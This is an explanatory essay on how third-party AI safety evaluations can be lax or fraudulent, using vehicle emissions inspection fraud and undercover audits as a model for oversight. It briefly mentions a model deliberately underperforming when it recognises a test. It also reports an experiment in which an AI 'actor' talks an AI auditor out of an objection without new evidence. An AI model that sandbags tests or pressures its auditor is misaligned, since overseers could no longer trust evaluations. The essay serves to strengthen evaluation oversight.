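# Detecting lax and fraudulent third-party AI evaluation: lessons from vehicle inspection

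## How AI evaluations are made, and how a false pass can arise

In a third-party AI evaluation, an outside organisation tests an AI system or reviews its developer's safety claims. Developers commission these evaluations before releasing their most capable models, and governments increasingly rely on the results. An evaluator that tests carelessly, or reports tests it never ran, can produce a false pass, which is a passing result for a system that would have failed a competent and honest test.

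An overseer, such as a regulator, licensing body or accreditor, checks the evaluators. AI mostly lacks such overseers, but officials have overseen vehicle inspection for decades. Many governments license private garages to inspect exhaust emissions. Some garages pass cars that should fail, and officials try to catch them by sending in undercover cars, repeating tests and searching inspection databases. How much of this experience applies to AI depends on what an AI evaluation consists of and where in the process a false pass can arise.

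### One evaluation, step by step

Take a developer that wants to know, before release, whether its new model could carry out cyberattacks for someone who lacks the skill. It hires an evaluator. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.)

An evaluator usually gets access to the model through an API, which takes in prompts and returns answers but doesn't show what happens in between. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field and found that most evaluators have no better access than an ordinary user. Better access includes a version with the safety filters switched off, because a filter that blocks a request also hides whether the model could have fulfilled it. Providers also sometimes substitute a weaker model when their servers are overloaded, or update the model halfway through the test, and the evaluator may be unable to tell.

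Next, the evaluator chooses the tasks. In this example, it assembles 500 exercises, each a deliberately vulnerable computer system with a secret string of text hidden inside. A model solves the task by breaking in and returning the string. Security specialists call this format "capture the flag". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, expects a reviewer of test methods to ask, among other things, whether such exercises measure real attacking ability or only skill at puzzles.

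A model given only a bare instruction often does much worse than the same model given a good prompt, a command line and the chance to try again after a failure. Evaluators try to close this gap through elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and sometimes extra training to bring out the most a model can do. Elicitation takes skill and a lot of time, but Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks and often have only days, with a fraction of the computing budget of the developer's own teams.

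The evaluator then runs the tasks, ideally several times each, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Software keeps a transcript of everything the model received and produced. Small choices at this stage can change the results. The Frontier Model Forum mentions minor changes in a prompt's wording and the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the answers are.

Scoring is easy when an answer can be checked against a hidden string. When the task is to write a workable plan of attack, a human expert or a second AI model has to grade the answer against a rubric, which may contain unnoticed biases.

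The score is then compared with a threshold. Suppose the developer's safety policy treats a model as dangerous if it solves 20 percent or more of the tasks. Real policies are often vaguer, and Brundage and colleagues note that the criteria for passing are frequently implicit. Finally, the evaluator writes a report, which the developer may summarise in the system card, the document released with the model. Some system cards omit the evaluation method or the evaluator's name.

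A model passes a test for dangerous abilities when it fails to complete the tasks. An evaluator that writes poor prompts, gives up early or overlooks a broken tool will see fewer tasks solved, which makes the model look safer. Carelessness therefore makes a pass more likely, even when nobody intends to mislead. For the same reason, the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

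### Who tests, and who checks the testers

Few organisations do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised workforce was probably a few hundred full-time staff in January 2026. Most private evaluators are non-profits with a particular focus. Apollo Research, with 15 to 20 people, looks mainly for deception by models, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. METR, one of the best known, has 21 to 50 staff. Governments also run evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has considerably fewer resources.

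The developer usually hires the evaluator. It takes part voluntarily, negotiates a confidential contract that sets scope, access and publication terms, and can decline to invite the evaluator back. Evaluators are funded partly by philanthropy and partly by developers, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some outside pressure by committing its signatories to independent external evaluation, so far as they can find qualified evaluators.

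AI developers also hire outside evaluators for reasons other than checking their work. The Frontier Model Forum describes member firms bringing in third parties to confirm internal results or study the same question with different methods, but also to supply expertise or extra staff during busy periods. An evaluator hired as extra staff is closer to a contractor than to an inspector, and a reader of the system card may not be able to tell which role the evaluator had.

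Nobody systematically supervises the evaluators. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which draws on interviews with practitioners, describes a field with no shared rules on independence, no accreditation that buyers can rely on, and no settled answer on who is liable when a system passes and later causes harm. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell from outside whether a firm is equipped to do the work. Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards among evaluators, but it gives no one the power to discipline them. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. A US bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license outside assessors of the largest developers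 as "independent verification organizations".

### Four levels of assurance

Evaluations differ greatly in depth, but readers can't tell from a "pass" alone how deep an evaluation went. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose labeling every audit of a leading AI company with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much the auditors accepted without checking.

| Level | Time and access | What it can miss | Estimated cost and readiness, January 2026 |
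|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of the model, some internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the system's workings, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
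| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any area of concern | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques unknown to the scheme's designers | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

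The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say the best practice had reached AAL-1 by January 2026, and that one of the first examples was METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Most assessments fell short of that level. They tested a changing system at a single point in time, examined the model but seldom the company's security or decision-making, and almost never gave evaluators access to training data or the model's internals. The worst gap for an overseer is in documentation. Public reports often omit critical details of method, and many evaluations depend on private prompts or specific settings that nobody has fully documented, which the authors judge makes independent verification nearly impossible.

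The levels mostly grade how hard it would be for a developer to deceive its auditor, and offer less protection against an auditor that deceives others. The safeguards against this at AAL-2 are accreditation, limits on how much the auditor may depend on one client, and disclosure of the terms of engagement. Only AAL-3 adds an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, and even then the scheme assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. An evaluator could therefore print "AAL-2" on a report after only two weeks' work, and probably only the developer would know, which has little reason to object to a pass.

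### Lax, fraudulent and mistaken evaluation

In a lax evaluation, the evaluator does carry out the test, but with too little effort or skill to find what it was meant to detect. In a fraudulent evaluation, the evaluator knowingly misreports what it tested, how, or with what result. An honestly mistaken evaluation is competent by the standards of its time and truthfully reported, but still reaches the wrong answer. Laxity and fraud do not always lead to a false pass, because the model may be harmless, and an invented report that calls it harmless is then correct by luck. The overseer should still want to know about the laxity or fraud, because the same evaluator will be testing the next model.

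Suppose an evaluator runs 50 of the 500 tasks but reports running all 500. This is fraud whatever the model's ability, and it can also make a wrong result more likely. Take a model that would solve 25 percent of such tasks in the long run, which is above the 20 percent line. If the tasks behave like independent draws, an honest run of all 500 would put the model below the line less than 1 percent of the time, while a random 50 would do so about one time in six. If the evaluator had written "we ran 50 tasks, chosen at random", the same work would have been lax at worst, and readers could have allowed for the uncertainty.

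Now suppose the evaluator runs all 500 but with weak elicitation. The model solves 12 percent with the evaluator's bare prompt, but it solves 25 percent with good tools. The transcripts are genuine and the arithmetic is right, but more runs would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. This evaluation is clearly lax, but it is fraudulent only if the report claims an effort that the evaluator knows it did not make. How much effort is enough is unsettled. Brown told Fathom that there are "no hard standards that say: this is what sufficient testing looks like". An evaluator that had five days and a slow connection may have done all that anyone could in the time. Its work was still too thin to find the danger, so the result is lax in the sense used here, though most of the blame may lie with whoever set the deadline.

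A third evaluator tests an earlier version of the model than the one the developer releases. Whether the evaluator is at fault depends on what it knew and what it wrote. If the report names the earlier version, it is true, and anyone who reads it as a verdict on the released version is mistaken. But the report might name the released version instead. In that case, the evaluator made an honest mistake if the developer switched versions without telling it and it had no way to detect the switch. It was lax if it could have checked but didn't, and it committed fraud if it knew. The honest, lax and fraudulent reports can be identical, including the score. At AAL-2, auditors would build a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the model in public use, which would help detect a switch.

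The last evaluator carries out a poor test exactly as designed. It tries to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but its questions about pathogens turn out to measure only textbook microbiology. This is an honest mistake if experts at the time knew of nothing better, but the work is lax if a competent colleague would have seen the flaw, however carefully the evaluator followed its protocol.

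An overseer reviewing any of these reports must establish that the test ran, that it ran on the right system, that the evaluator applied due effort, and that the report is truthful. Complete and trustworthy records could settle most disputes over whether a test ran, on which version, and with what result. Effort is harder to establish because someone has to judge what a competent evaluator would have done, and in a young field competent people disagree about that. An honestly mistaken evaluation can satisfy all four conditions, and preventing such mistakes requires better science, which supervision alone will not supply. A tested system may also interfere with its own test, for instance by deliberately performing badly when it recognises that it is being tested.

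### Known and alleged cases

No court or regulator appears to have found that a third-party evaluator fabricated a safety evaluation of an AI model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the contracts are confidential, the published reports give little detail, and no one is responsible for looking for fabrication.

The nearest well-documented case involves a different kind of AI product: scanners sold by the American company Evolv, which use machine learning to detect weapons as people walk through. In March 2022 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a test report that gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* revealed that a private version of the report gave it 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, which it had missed in 42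 percent of 24 walkthroughs. The evaluators had recommended full transparency with potential customers.

IPVM, a research firm that covers the security industry, obtained the documents through a public-records request. According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, Evolv paid for the test (about $20,000, by two sources' estimates), drafted the scoring criteria, and marked up at least 14 drafts of the report, while advertising the centre as "fully independent". NCS4 denied that Evolv had edited the report directly. It said that the tracked changes were a way to collect feedback, that it had altered no individual ratings, and that its reports record observations and do not validate a product. Evolv argued that publishing the weaknesses would show attackers how to exploit them.

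The evaluators in this case ran a real test on the right scanner and recorded its failures, but the public report didn't match the private one. An overseer with both versions could have found the discrepancy in an afternoon. IPVM found it because the centre belongs to a state university and has to answer public records requests, which private AI evaluators generally don't have to do.

The client can also misstate the testing. Silicon UK reported that Evolv later reworded a press release about testing by a British government agency after the BBC found that the agency does not do that kind of testing. Metrix NDT, the private company that had run the tests, objected to Evolv's claim that Metrix had "validated" the scanner.

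Accusations of fabrication have surfaced in security compliance, a related field in which companies buy audits against standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 to show that they protect data properly. Leading AI developers buy SOC 2 audits too. In March 2026 an anonymous author writing as deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the start-up Delve, which sells software to automate such audits, of producing fake evidence and drafting auditors' conclusions for firms that then signed them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) repeated the charges with the caveat "if accurate" and warned that companies relying on flawed certificates might be liable themselves. The accelerator Y Combinator quietly dropped the firm, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. These are accusations rather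 than findings, but if they are true, they describe the purest form of fraudulent evaluation, a signed report for work that was never done.

Certificates can also be false without any certifier's help. In August 2026, the former chief executive of the data-centre company AiNet paid $1.8 million to resolve a false-claims case involving an allegedly falsified certification (Hindustan Times, *Indian origin ex-CEO of AiNet pays USD 1.8 million to resolve case*, 2026).

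### Vehicle emissions inspection

Many countries require cars to pass a periodic emissions test, which in much of the United States is done by private garages licensed by the state. In the older tailpipe test, an inspector puts a probe in the exhaust while the engine idles or the wheels turn on rollers, and an analyser measures pollutants such as carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel. Newer cars have onboard diagnostics, a computer that records faults in the emission controls, and the inspector plugs in a reader to download those records. An inspector can cheat on either test by substituting another car. In clean piping, the inspector enters the details of a dirty car but puts the probe in the exhaust of a clean one. In clean scanning, the inspector plugs the reader into a car without faults instead of the one named in the paperwork. In both cases the equipment works correctly but stores a genuine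 measurement under the wrong car's name.

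## Why inspectors paid by the inspected pass what they should fail

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites estimates from California, New York and Mexico that private inspectors fraudulently pass between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should fail. In New York State between 2007 and 2010, the fee itself gave garages no reason to do this, because they earned the same amount for an emissions inspection whether the car passed or failed, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Testing another car in place of one that would fail takes effort and puts the garage's licence at risk. A failed car can also bring in repair work, which could give garages a reason to be too strict.

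Economists explain this by a conflict of interest:

1. The car's owner chooses the garage and pays it.
2. The owner can go to another garage next time.
3. The owner wants a pass.
4. A false pass seldom comes to light.
5. A lenient garage therefore keeps more customers than a strict one, at little risk.

A garage that fails a car mainly risks losing the owner's future business. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, which needed more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year, about half of it gross profit for the garage. The repair work from a failed test was worth much less, because the owner could have the car retested elsewhere or get a one-year exemption after spending $450. The risk of being punished for passing a car that should fail was also modest. In 2010 New York revoked the inspection licences of 66 stations and suspended those of 109, which together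 made up fewer than 2 percent of the stations in the study.

### Separating leniency from cleaner cars

A high pass rate by itself is weak evidence of leniency, because some garages test newer cars. To measure it, a researcher needs to know how many of the same cars would have failed an honest test.

*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard 1998) compared the results of California's roadside tests with those of similar cars at private garages. State officials stopped about 2,500 cars a year at random and tested them, with no penalty for drivers whose cars failed. According to Hubbard's later summary in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2001), inspectors at private firms cut the share of cars that failed from about 40 percent to about 20 percent.

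Some of that gap could have an innocent cause, since owners may tune up a car before a scheduled inspection but not before a random stop. Other patterns in the data are harder to explain by tune-ups. Similar cars failed much more often at chain stores such as Sears than at independent garages, and more often at firms with many inspectors, where each inspector gains less from keeping a customer. The leniency also disappeared for late-model cars at new-car dealers when a warranty covered emission repairs, which left owners little reason to mind a fail and dealers little reason to avoid giving one.

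Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, studied what happened when New York tightened its limits on two pollutants for older cars on 1 April 2003. For model years 1983 to 1990, for instance, the hydrocarbon limit on the four-minute test dropped from 1.2 to 0.8 grams per mile. They compared about 95,000 first tests from the three months before the change with about 118,000 from the three months after it. Before the change, 85.3 percent of the cars passed, including the 14.5 percent of all cars tested that were too dirty for the new limits. With the same mix of cars and no change in behaviour, the pass rate should have dropped to 70.8 percent. It dropped only to 79.1 percent, so more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing still tested clean enough to pass.

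Repairs can't explain the shift, because it appeared within hours of the new limits taking effect. Owners also had little reason to repair their cars in advance, since a retest after a repair was free. Owners of older cars didn't rush to have them tested in March, either.

The likely explanation is a rule that let inspectors abort the first test twice without reporting it, in case the equipment malfunctioned or they made a mistake. An inspector could stop a test the car seemed likely to fail, then adjust the car or test another in its place (clean piping). Many of the extra passes had readings far below the limit, which Pierce and Snyder consider more typical of clean piping than of a properly warmed-up engine. They could not tell which individual tests were fraudulent, because the manipulation was visible only in the distribution of thousands of results.

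### Customers who leave and rivals who take them

Hubbard's later paper tested whether garages lose customers by being strict. He took 7,519 cars inspected in late 1992 at a cluster of 29 firms in Fresno, California, and found the 1990 inspection records for 2,704 of them. Among those inspected in Fresno County in 1990, 38.8 percent of the cars that had passed came back to the same firm, compared with 25.3 percent of those that had failed. In a statistical model that allowed for prices and other differences between firms, a pass made drivers about 30 percent more likely to return. Hubbard considered whether people who move often might drive dirtier cars, which could explain the gap, but newcomers to Fresno failed no more often than other drivers with similar cars.

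He estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a firm $97.69 in monthly inspection revenue, roughly the price of three inspections, and $46.71 in profit. The loss is so large because firms with high failure rates attracted fewer customers in general, not only fewer of the drivers they had failed. Regulators had kept those rates from being published, but drivers had apparently heard which garages passed cars easily.

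If garages are lenient because customers can leave, they should be more lenient where leaving is easier. Bennett and colleagues tested this with 28 million onboard diagnostics tests from 11,423 New York stations. They compared cars of the same make, model and age, with similar mileage and in the same area. They also counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each additional rival led to about one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed.

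An effect this small could easily come from an unnoticed difference between busy and quiet districts, so the economists looked for cases where competition should have no effect. Some city governments, universities and utilities run stations that test only their own vehicles, so these stations have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals nearby. Owners of luxury cars are less inclined to switch garages, and competition had no clear effect on those cars' test results either.

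The most telling comparison is between cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and later models, for which one form of cheating is harder. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which stay unset until the car has been driven for a while. The older cars could pass with two indicators unset, and the newer ones with only one. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside found that erasing the codes got half of the failing cars through when two unset indicators were allowed, and half as many when only one was. Bennett and colleagues found that an extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on the newer ones. Cheating by erasing codes would explain such a sharp break between model years 2000 and 2001, whereas better-maintained cars in busy districts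 would not.

Competition from close neighbours produced at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, by the paper's estimate. The true figure could be much higher, because drivers can travel further than two blocks for an easy test. The study can't be certain of the cause, since garages choose where to open. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) addressed this problem using 22.5 million Swedish inspections from 2010 to 2015. It used instrumental variables, a technique that isolates changes in competition unrelated to the cars being tested. Competition made inspectors more lenient there too, although Sweden had designed its market to discourage this.

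### The garage or the inspector

An overseer also needs to know whether leniency comes from the firm or from the individual inspector. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, studied 1,104 inspectors who had worked at more than one station in a large northern US state and had together carried out about 868,000 tests. For each inspector, they estimated a station's leniency from the results of the other inspectors there, adjusted for the cars tested. They then compared each inspector's own results across stations, so that a naturally strict inspector counted as strict at every station.

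When an inspector moved to a station with a pass rate 10 points higher, the inspector's own pass rate rose by only about 1.8 points. The change came almost at once. The effect was larger at large stations and smaller for inspectors who carried out many tests. Inspectors choose their jobs, so the comparison was not an experiment, and it can't show whether pay, instructions or colleagues caused the change.

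Still, the result suggests that closing a lenient garage solves only part of the problem if its inspectors find work at another, which may not be hard. In *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover*, Pierce and Snyder argue that customers' demand for fraud helps dishonest inspectors keep their jobs longer.

### Whether the argument applies to AI evaluators

Some AI evaluators refuse developers' money, so the first step in the argument does not apply to them. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. Its income comes mostly from philanthropy, plus a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. The research institute Epoch AI, which also builds AI benchmarks, relies mainly on donors too. But the developer still decides whom to invite, and the New York garages show that an inspector can be lenient for reasons largely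 unrelated to the inspection fee.

AI developers have fewer evaluators to choose from than drivers have garages. On the evidence from New York and Sweden, this should reduce the pressure to be lenient. However, evaluators also have very few clients, so one that offends a leading developer could lose a large part of its work, whereas a garage that loses a driver has many other customers. Developers can also often do without outside evaluation altogether, while drivers need an inspection to keep their cars on the road.

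The approval of new car models in Europe is a closer parallel, because a few large manufacturers directly pay the organisations that test their cars. According to AutoInformed's *Swedish Government Leaves Vehicle Inspection Intervals Intact*, the European Commission considered this enough of a conflict of interest to propose changing how the testers are paid.

The assumption that the client wants a pass is weaker for AI. Hubbard notes that an emissions inspection has little or no private value to the driver, who breathes only a tiny share of the car's exhaust. An AI developer, by contrast, can gain a good deal from learning about a flaw before its customers or attackers do. But it can also learn the truth privately and publish something more flattering, as the two versions of the Evolv report show. And when a flaw would mostly harm outsiders and fixing it would delay a profitable release,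 the developer is closer to a driver with a dirty exhaust.

A false pass is more likely to come to light if the developer releases the model, because thousands of people will then try to make it misbehave and other evaluators can test it again. Nobody does this to a car that has just passed its inspection. An evaluator that missed something obvious therefore risks embarrassment, though it can often say that better elicitation methods appeared later, which is sometimes true. Outsiders can't test a model that the developer uses only internally.

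The most hopeful objection to this argument is that a reputation for rigour may be worth more to an evaluator than any single contract. In Fresno, garages benefited from a reputation for leniency, because the only people choosing a garage were drivers who wanted to pass. AI evaluators also have to impress donors, governments and the press. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave Epoch AI more than $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. That is nearly 40 times the top estimate for a basic AAL-1 audit. An organisation with such backing can risk annoying a developer. But reputation rewards rigour only if these audiences can recognise it, and published reports often leave out the details of method they would need to do so.

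### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no fees still needs access to the models, and a developer can withdraw access as easily as it can stop paying. METR uses "significant free tokens" (free use of AI models) for its evaluations, research and engineering. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, explained that several developers also give it continuing free access for research when no evaluation is under way. An evaluator that fell out with such a developer could lose this research access as well as the evaluation work.

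METR's early history shows how weak an evaluator's position can be. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, without the right to tell outsiders what it found, and without enough access for a proper evaluation. Its position has since improved. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment of the risk of rogue AI agents inside developers, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

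Even so, the need for access can shape what readers learn. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, noted in a post on the forum LessWrong that METR had deliberately made this assessment very hard to use for comparing companies. He explains that an assessor might do that because a developer takes a bigger risk by sharing private information if the result may be an unfavourable ranking. This is a reasonable trade and nothing like a false pass, but readers get less information because the developers had to agree to take part.

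Shlegeris also describes the problem an assessor faces when a developer refuses to share information. If the assessor makes its best guess, a developer with something to hide benefits from staying silent, but if it assumes the worst, the developer can dismiss the result as uninformed. The website AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. An evaluator that loses access may therefore also lose some of its authority.

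Some evaluators depend more than others on developers' goodwill. Shlegeris writes that being shut out by developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" for Redwood. The Redwood work he lists, such as its review of OpenAI's training practices, analyses evidence that others have produced. He calls this "evidence analysis", as opposed to "fact generation", which includes running the tests. Unlike reviewing a published argument, testing unreleased models requires the developer's goodwill, so the pressure to please developers is strongest on the evaluators who produce the results that everyone else relies on.

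If a developer cuts off a respected evaluator just after a critical report, people may notice and suspect retaliation, provided that the evaluator's contract allows it to tell them. But a developer can also retaliate less visibly, by granting access a week later than last time or leaving out the version without safety filters. Outsiders would have trouble telling this from the effects of a busy schedule. An overseer that assigned evaluators to developers would also have to guarantee the evaluators access.

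If evaluators give in to the companies that pay them, the result will probably look more like the aborted tests in New York than like an invented report. An evaluator makes many legitimate choices during a test, such as whether to discard a run because a tool seemed broken, or whether to try a stronger prompt after a weak result. It can make each of these choices in the company's favor without writing anything false. Whether and how often this happens is unknown. The economists needed hundreds of thousands of tests to detect leniency in garages, and AI evaluations are far too few and too varied for the same analysis.

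### When AI systems do the testing

Evaluators can hand much of their work to AI systems, which can write test tasks, run them and grade the transcripts. The developer may still influence an AI grader's judgement by supplying much of the material it relies on, even though the grader has no fees or career to protect and so seems free of the usual conflict of interest.

Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which one AI system, the "actor", made a decision, such as certifying a model for release, and submitted its evidence to an AI auditor. All 150 cases were borderline, with some evidence for the decision but not enough to satisfy the stated policy. The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the actor could then respond before the final verdict.

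In one case, a model had met its overall target but performed poorly for some small-business customers. The auditor correctly objected. The actor conceded that its evidence was incomplete, but argued that it was reasonable to certify the model, disclose the weakness and leave the rest to follow-up tests. In about 12 percent of cases, a reply like this, with no new evidence, turned an unfavourable verdict into a favourable one, often with caveats. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and insist on evidence reduced this to 4 percent. The remaining failures were all in cases about the documents that developers publish with their models. Of the three kinds of case tested, this kind is the closest to an AI evaluator's work.

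When the actor could not respond, the auditor made no such mistakes in 25 cases. That is a small sample, and an auditor with a true error rate of 12 percent would do the same about 4 percent of the time. The cases were also designed to be difficult, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary audits. But the experiment shows that an AI auditor with no financial motive can notice a problem and then be talked out of it. Strange Loop Canon compares this with a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where pollution auditors reported less reliably when the firms they audited chose and paid them. It suggests that context biases an AI auditor as fees bias a human one.

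The two kinds of pressure can combine. If an evaluator grades its tests with a model run on free tokens from the developer under test, it depends on that developer for the grader as well as for the model being tested. The people who run the evaluation still decide which explanations the grader sees, and whether to run it again when they dislike its answer.

Strange Loop Canon proposes that once an AI auditor has objected that a requirement is unmet, it may change its verdict to a pass only if it receives evidence that meets the requirement, or withdraws the requirement and explains why. The author admits that this may be too strict, because a better analysis of the same facts can sometimes justify changing the verdict.

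## Undercover cars: testing inspectors with a known fault

Pierce and Snyder could show that New York garages manipulated emissions tests, but not which tests, because no one knew the true condition of any particular car. An overseer can avoid this problem by supplying the car. If a state agency breaks the car's emission controls before the inspection, it knows that the car should fail and that any pass is false.

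### How an undercover visit works

The agency buys an ordinary used car and gives it a fault, such as a fuel cap that leaks. Technicians confirm that the car now fails the test and record exactly what they did to it. An agent then drives it to a garage, poses as the owner and asks for an inspection. If the car passes, the agency knows who passed it, when and where. A careful agency also retests the car afterwards, in case the garage argues that the fault was intermittent.

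The US federal rule on undercover visits dates from 1992. The *Quality assurance* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (title 40, section 51.363) requires a state with an emissions programme to make at least as many undercover visits a year as it has inspectors, using cars set to fail. The state may visit some inspectors several times and others not at all. It must visit each garage that does both tests and repairs at least once a year. If the car fails its tailpipe test there, the undercover agent pays for the repair and has the car tested again. At stations that do more than 4,000 tests a year, officials must also watch each inspector from a distance at least once a year, for instance through binoculars.

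Much of the rule is about keeping the visits secret. States need enough cars and agents to rotate both frequently, and the cars must cover the full range of engine technologies and faults. Officials also need access to the inspection database to create records for the undercover cars, since a garage might become suspicious if it found no history for a car. The written record of each visit must be good enough for a legal case. The agency's auditors must be audited at least once a year.

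Breaking a car's emission controls is normally illegal under the Clean Air Act. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Memorandum of Exemption for Investigations* (1999), a form that a state signs with the agency, permits it for undercover audits. The state must list every car it alters, with the dates of alteration and restoration. When it retires a car, it must scrap it, store it or restore it to its certified condition, so that the altered car isn't sold to an unsuspecting buyer. Violating any of these terms voids the exemption.

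Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data analysis and reporting* section, states must also tell the EPA each year how many visits they made with a car set to fail and how many of those visits ended in a false pass. Dividing the second number by the first gives a direct estimate of how often garages pass faulty cars. Economists otherwise have to infer this rate from the results of cars whose condition they don't know.

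### What undercover visits have found

Undercover visits in California have found plenty of fraud, though officials have often described it without giving a rate. In the Los Angeles Times' 2010 article *‘Widespread fraud’ in California’s smog test program*, Tom Cackette of the state's Air Resources Board described clean piping and said that undercover work showed it was prevalent. His agency had a reason to stress the problem, because it was sponsoring a bill to bar low-performing stations from testing.

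An older experiment in the Los Angeles area produced more exact figures, but mainly about repairs. Researchers took more than 1,100 cars that had already failed an inspection and sent them covertly to randomly chosen stations to be inspected and repaired. Among the cars repaired at the first inspection, hydrocarbon emissions fell by 25 percent and carbon monoxide emissions by 14 percent. But when the engine idled, hydrocarbon emissions had risen in 35 percent of the cars and carbon monoxide emissions in 43 percent. *Clean on Paper, Dirty on the Road* (Glazer, Klein and Lave 1995), a critique of California's programme, puts the share of repaired cars with increased emissions at about half. Some of these increases may be due to incompetence and some to fraud, and an undercover test cannot always distinguish the two.

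The *2019 Annual Operations Report* of Georgia's Enhanced I/M (inspection and maintenance) Program describes a year of undercover work. A contractor with 18 cars and 11 agents covertly audited 691 of the 716 stations that were open all year. As a result, the state suspended the licences of four inspectors and no stations. For other reasons, it suspended the licences of two more inspectors and revoked those of eight.

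Four suspensions is surprisingly few. If each of the 691 stations had received one faulty car and 20 percent had passed it, there would have been about 138 false passes. That rate is the low end of the estimates that Bennett and colleagues cite for other places. Georgia's inspectors may have been much more honest than that, or they may have recognised the cars. The state may also have given some stations only a warning or a fine.

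Georgia collected fines for two ways of passing a faulty car. It collected $500 in a case where an inspector issued a passing certificate without testing the undercover car's fuel cap, and $2,000 in a case where a different cap was used after the original had failed, which is a small-scale form of clean piping. The first may have begun as laziness and the second was clearly deliberate, but in both cases the car was certified even though its own cap had not passed the test.

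British officials also pose as customers to check garages that carry out the MOT, the country's annual roadworthiness test. *Tackling MOT fraud*, a post on the official trade blog Matters of Testing, reports that officials investigated 511 garages and 483 testers in one year and stopped 45 of the garages from testing. These totals include ordinary site visits and surveillance, and many of the investigations began with a report of fraud, so the totals don't measure how common fraud is.

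California still sends out cars with implanted defects, but the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) calls this a "traditional" kind of investigation. The bureau, which licenses the state's inspection stations, now brings many cases on inspection data alone.

### How many visits it takes

Correctly failing one undercover car is weak evidence that a garage inspects properly. Suppose a garage passes faulty cars with probability q, independently on each visit. The chance that it correctly fails the car on all n visits is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^n. A garage that passes 30 percent of faulty cars has a 30 percent chance of being caught on one visit and an 83 percent chance over five.

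By the same formula, a garage that passes 45 percent of faulty cars has a 5 percent chance of catching the fault in five undercover cars in a row. So after five clean visits, the overseer can't rule out at the usual 95 percent confidence level that the garage passes nearly half of faulty cars.

| Undercover visits | Chance of catching a garage that passes 10% of faulty cars | Chance of catching one that passes 30% | Highest rate still possible after only clean visits (95% level) |
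|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 95% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 26% |
| 30 | 96% | over 99.9% | 10% |

With one visit a year, a garage that passes 30 percent of its faulty cars still has about one chance in six of going five years undetected. The overseer also learns less from the visits if a garage has several inspectors, because some may be stricter than others, and five visits to a garage with five inspectors may test each of them only once.

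Undercover visits are much better at measuring a whole industry than individual stations. If Georgia had sent one faulty car to each of its 691 audited stations and 20 percent had passed it, the state could have put the overall rate at between about 17 and 23 percent, but it would have known very little about most individual stations. To act against particular stations, it would have to revisit some of them, which it could choose using complaints or patterns in the inspection database.

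All of this assumes that a garage treats the agent like any other customer. Some garages may cheat only for regulars, or for people sent by a friend. An agent who is a stranger would measure a low q there, no matter how many times the agency repeated the visit.

### Paying the inspector to find the fault

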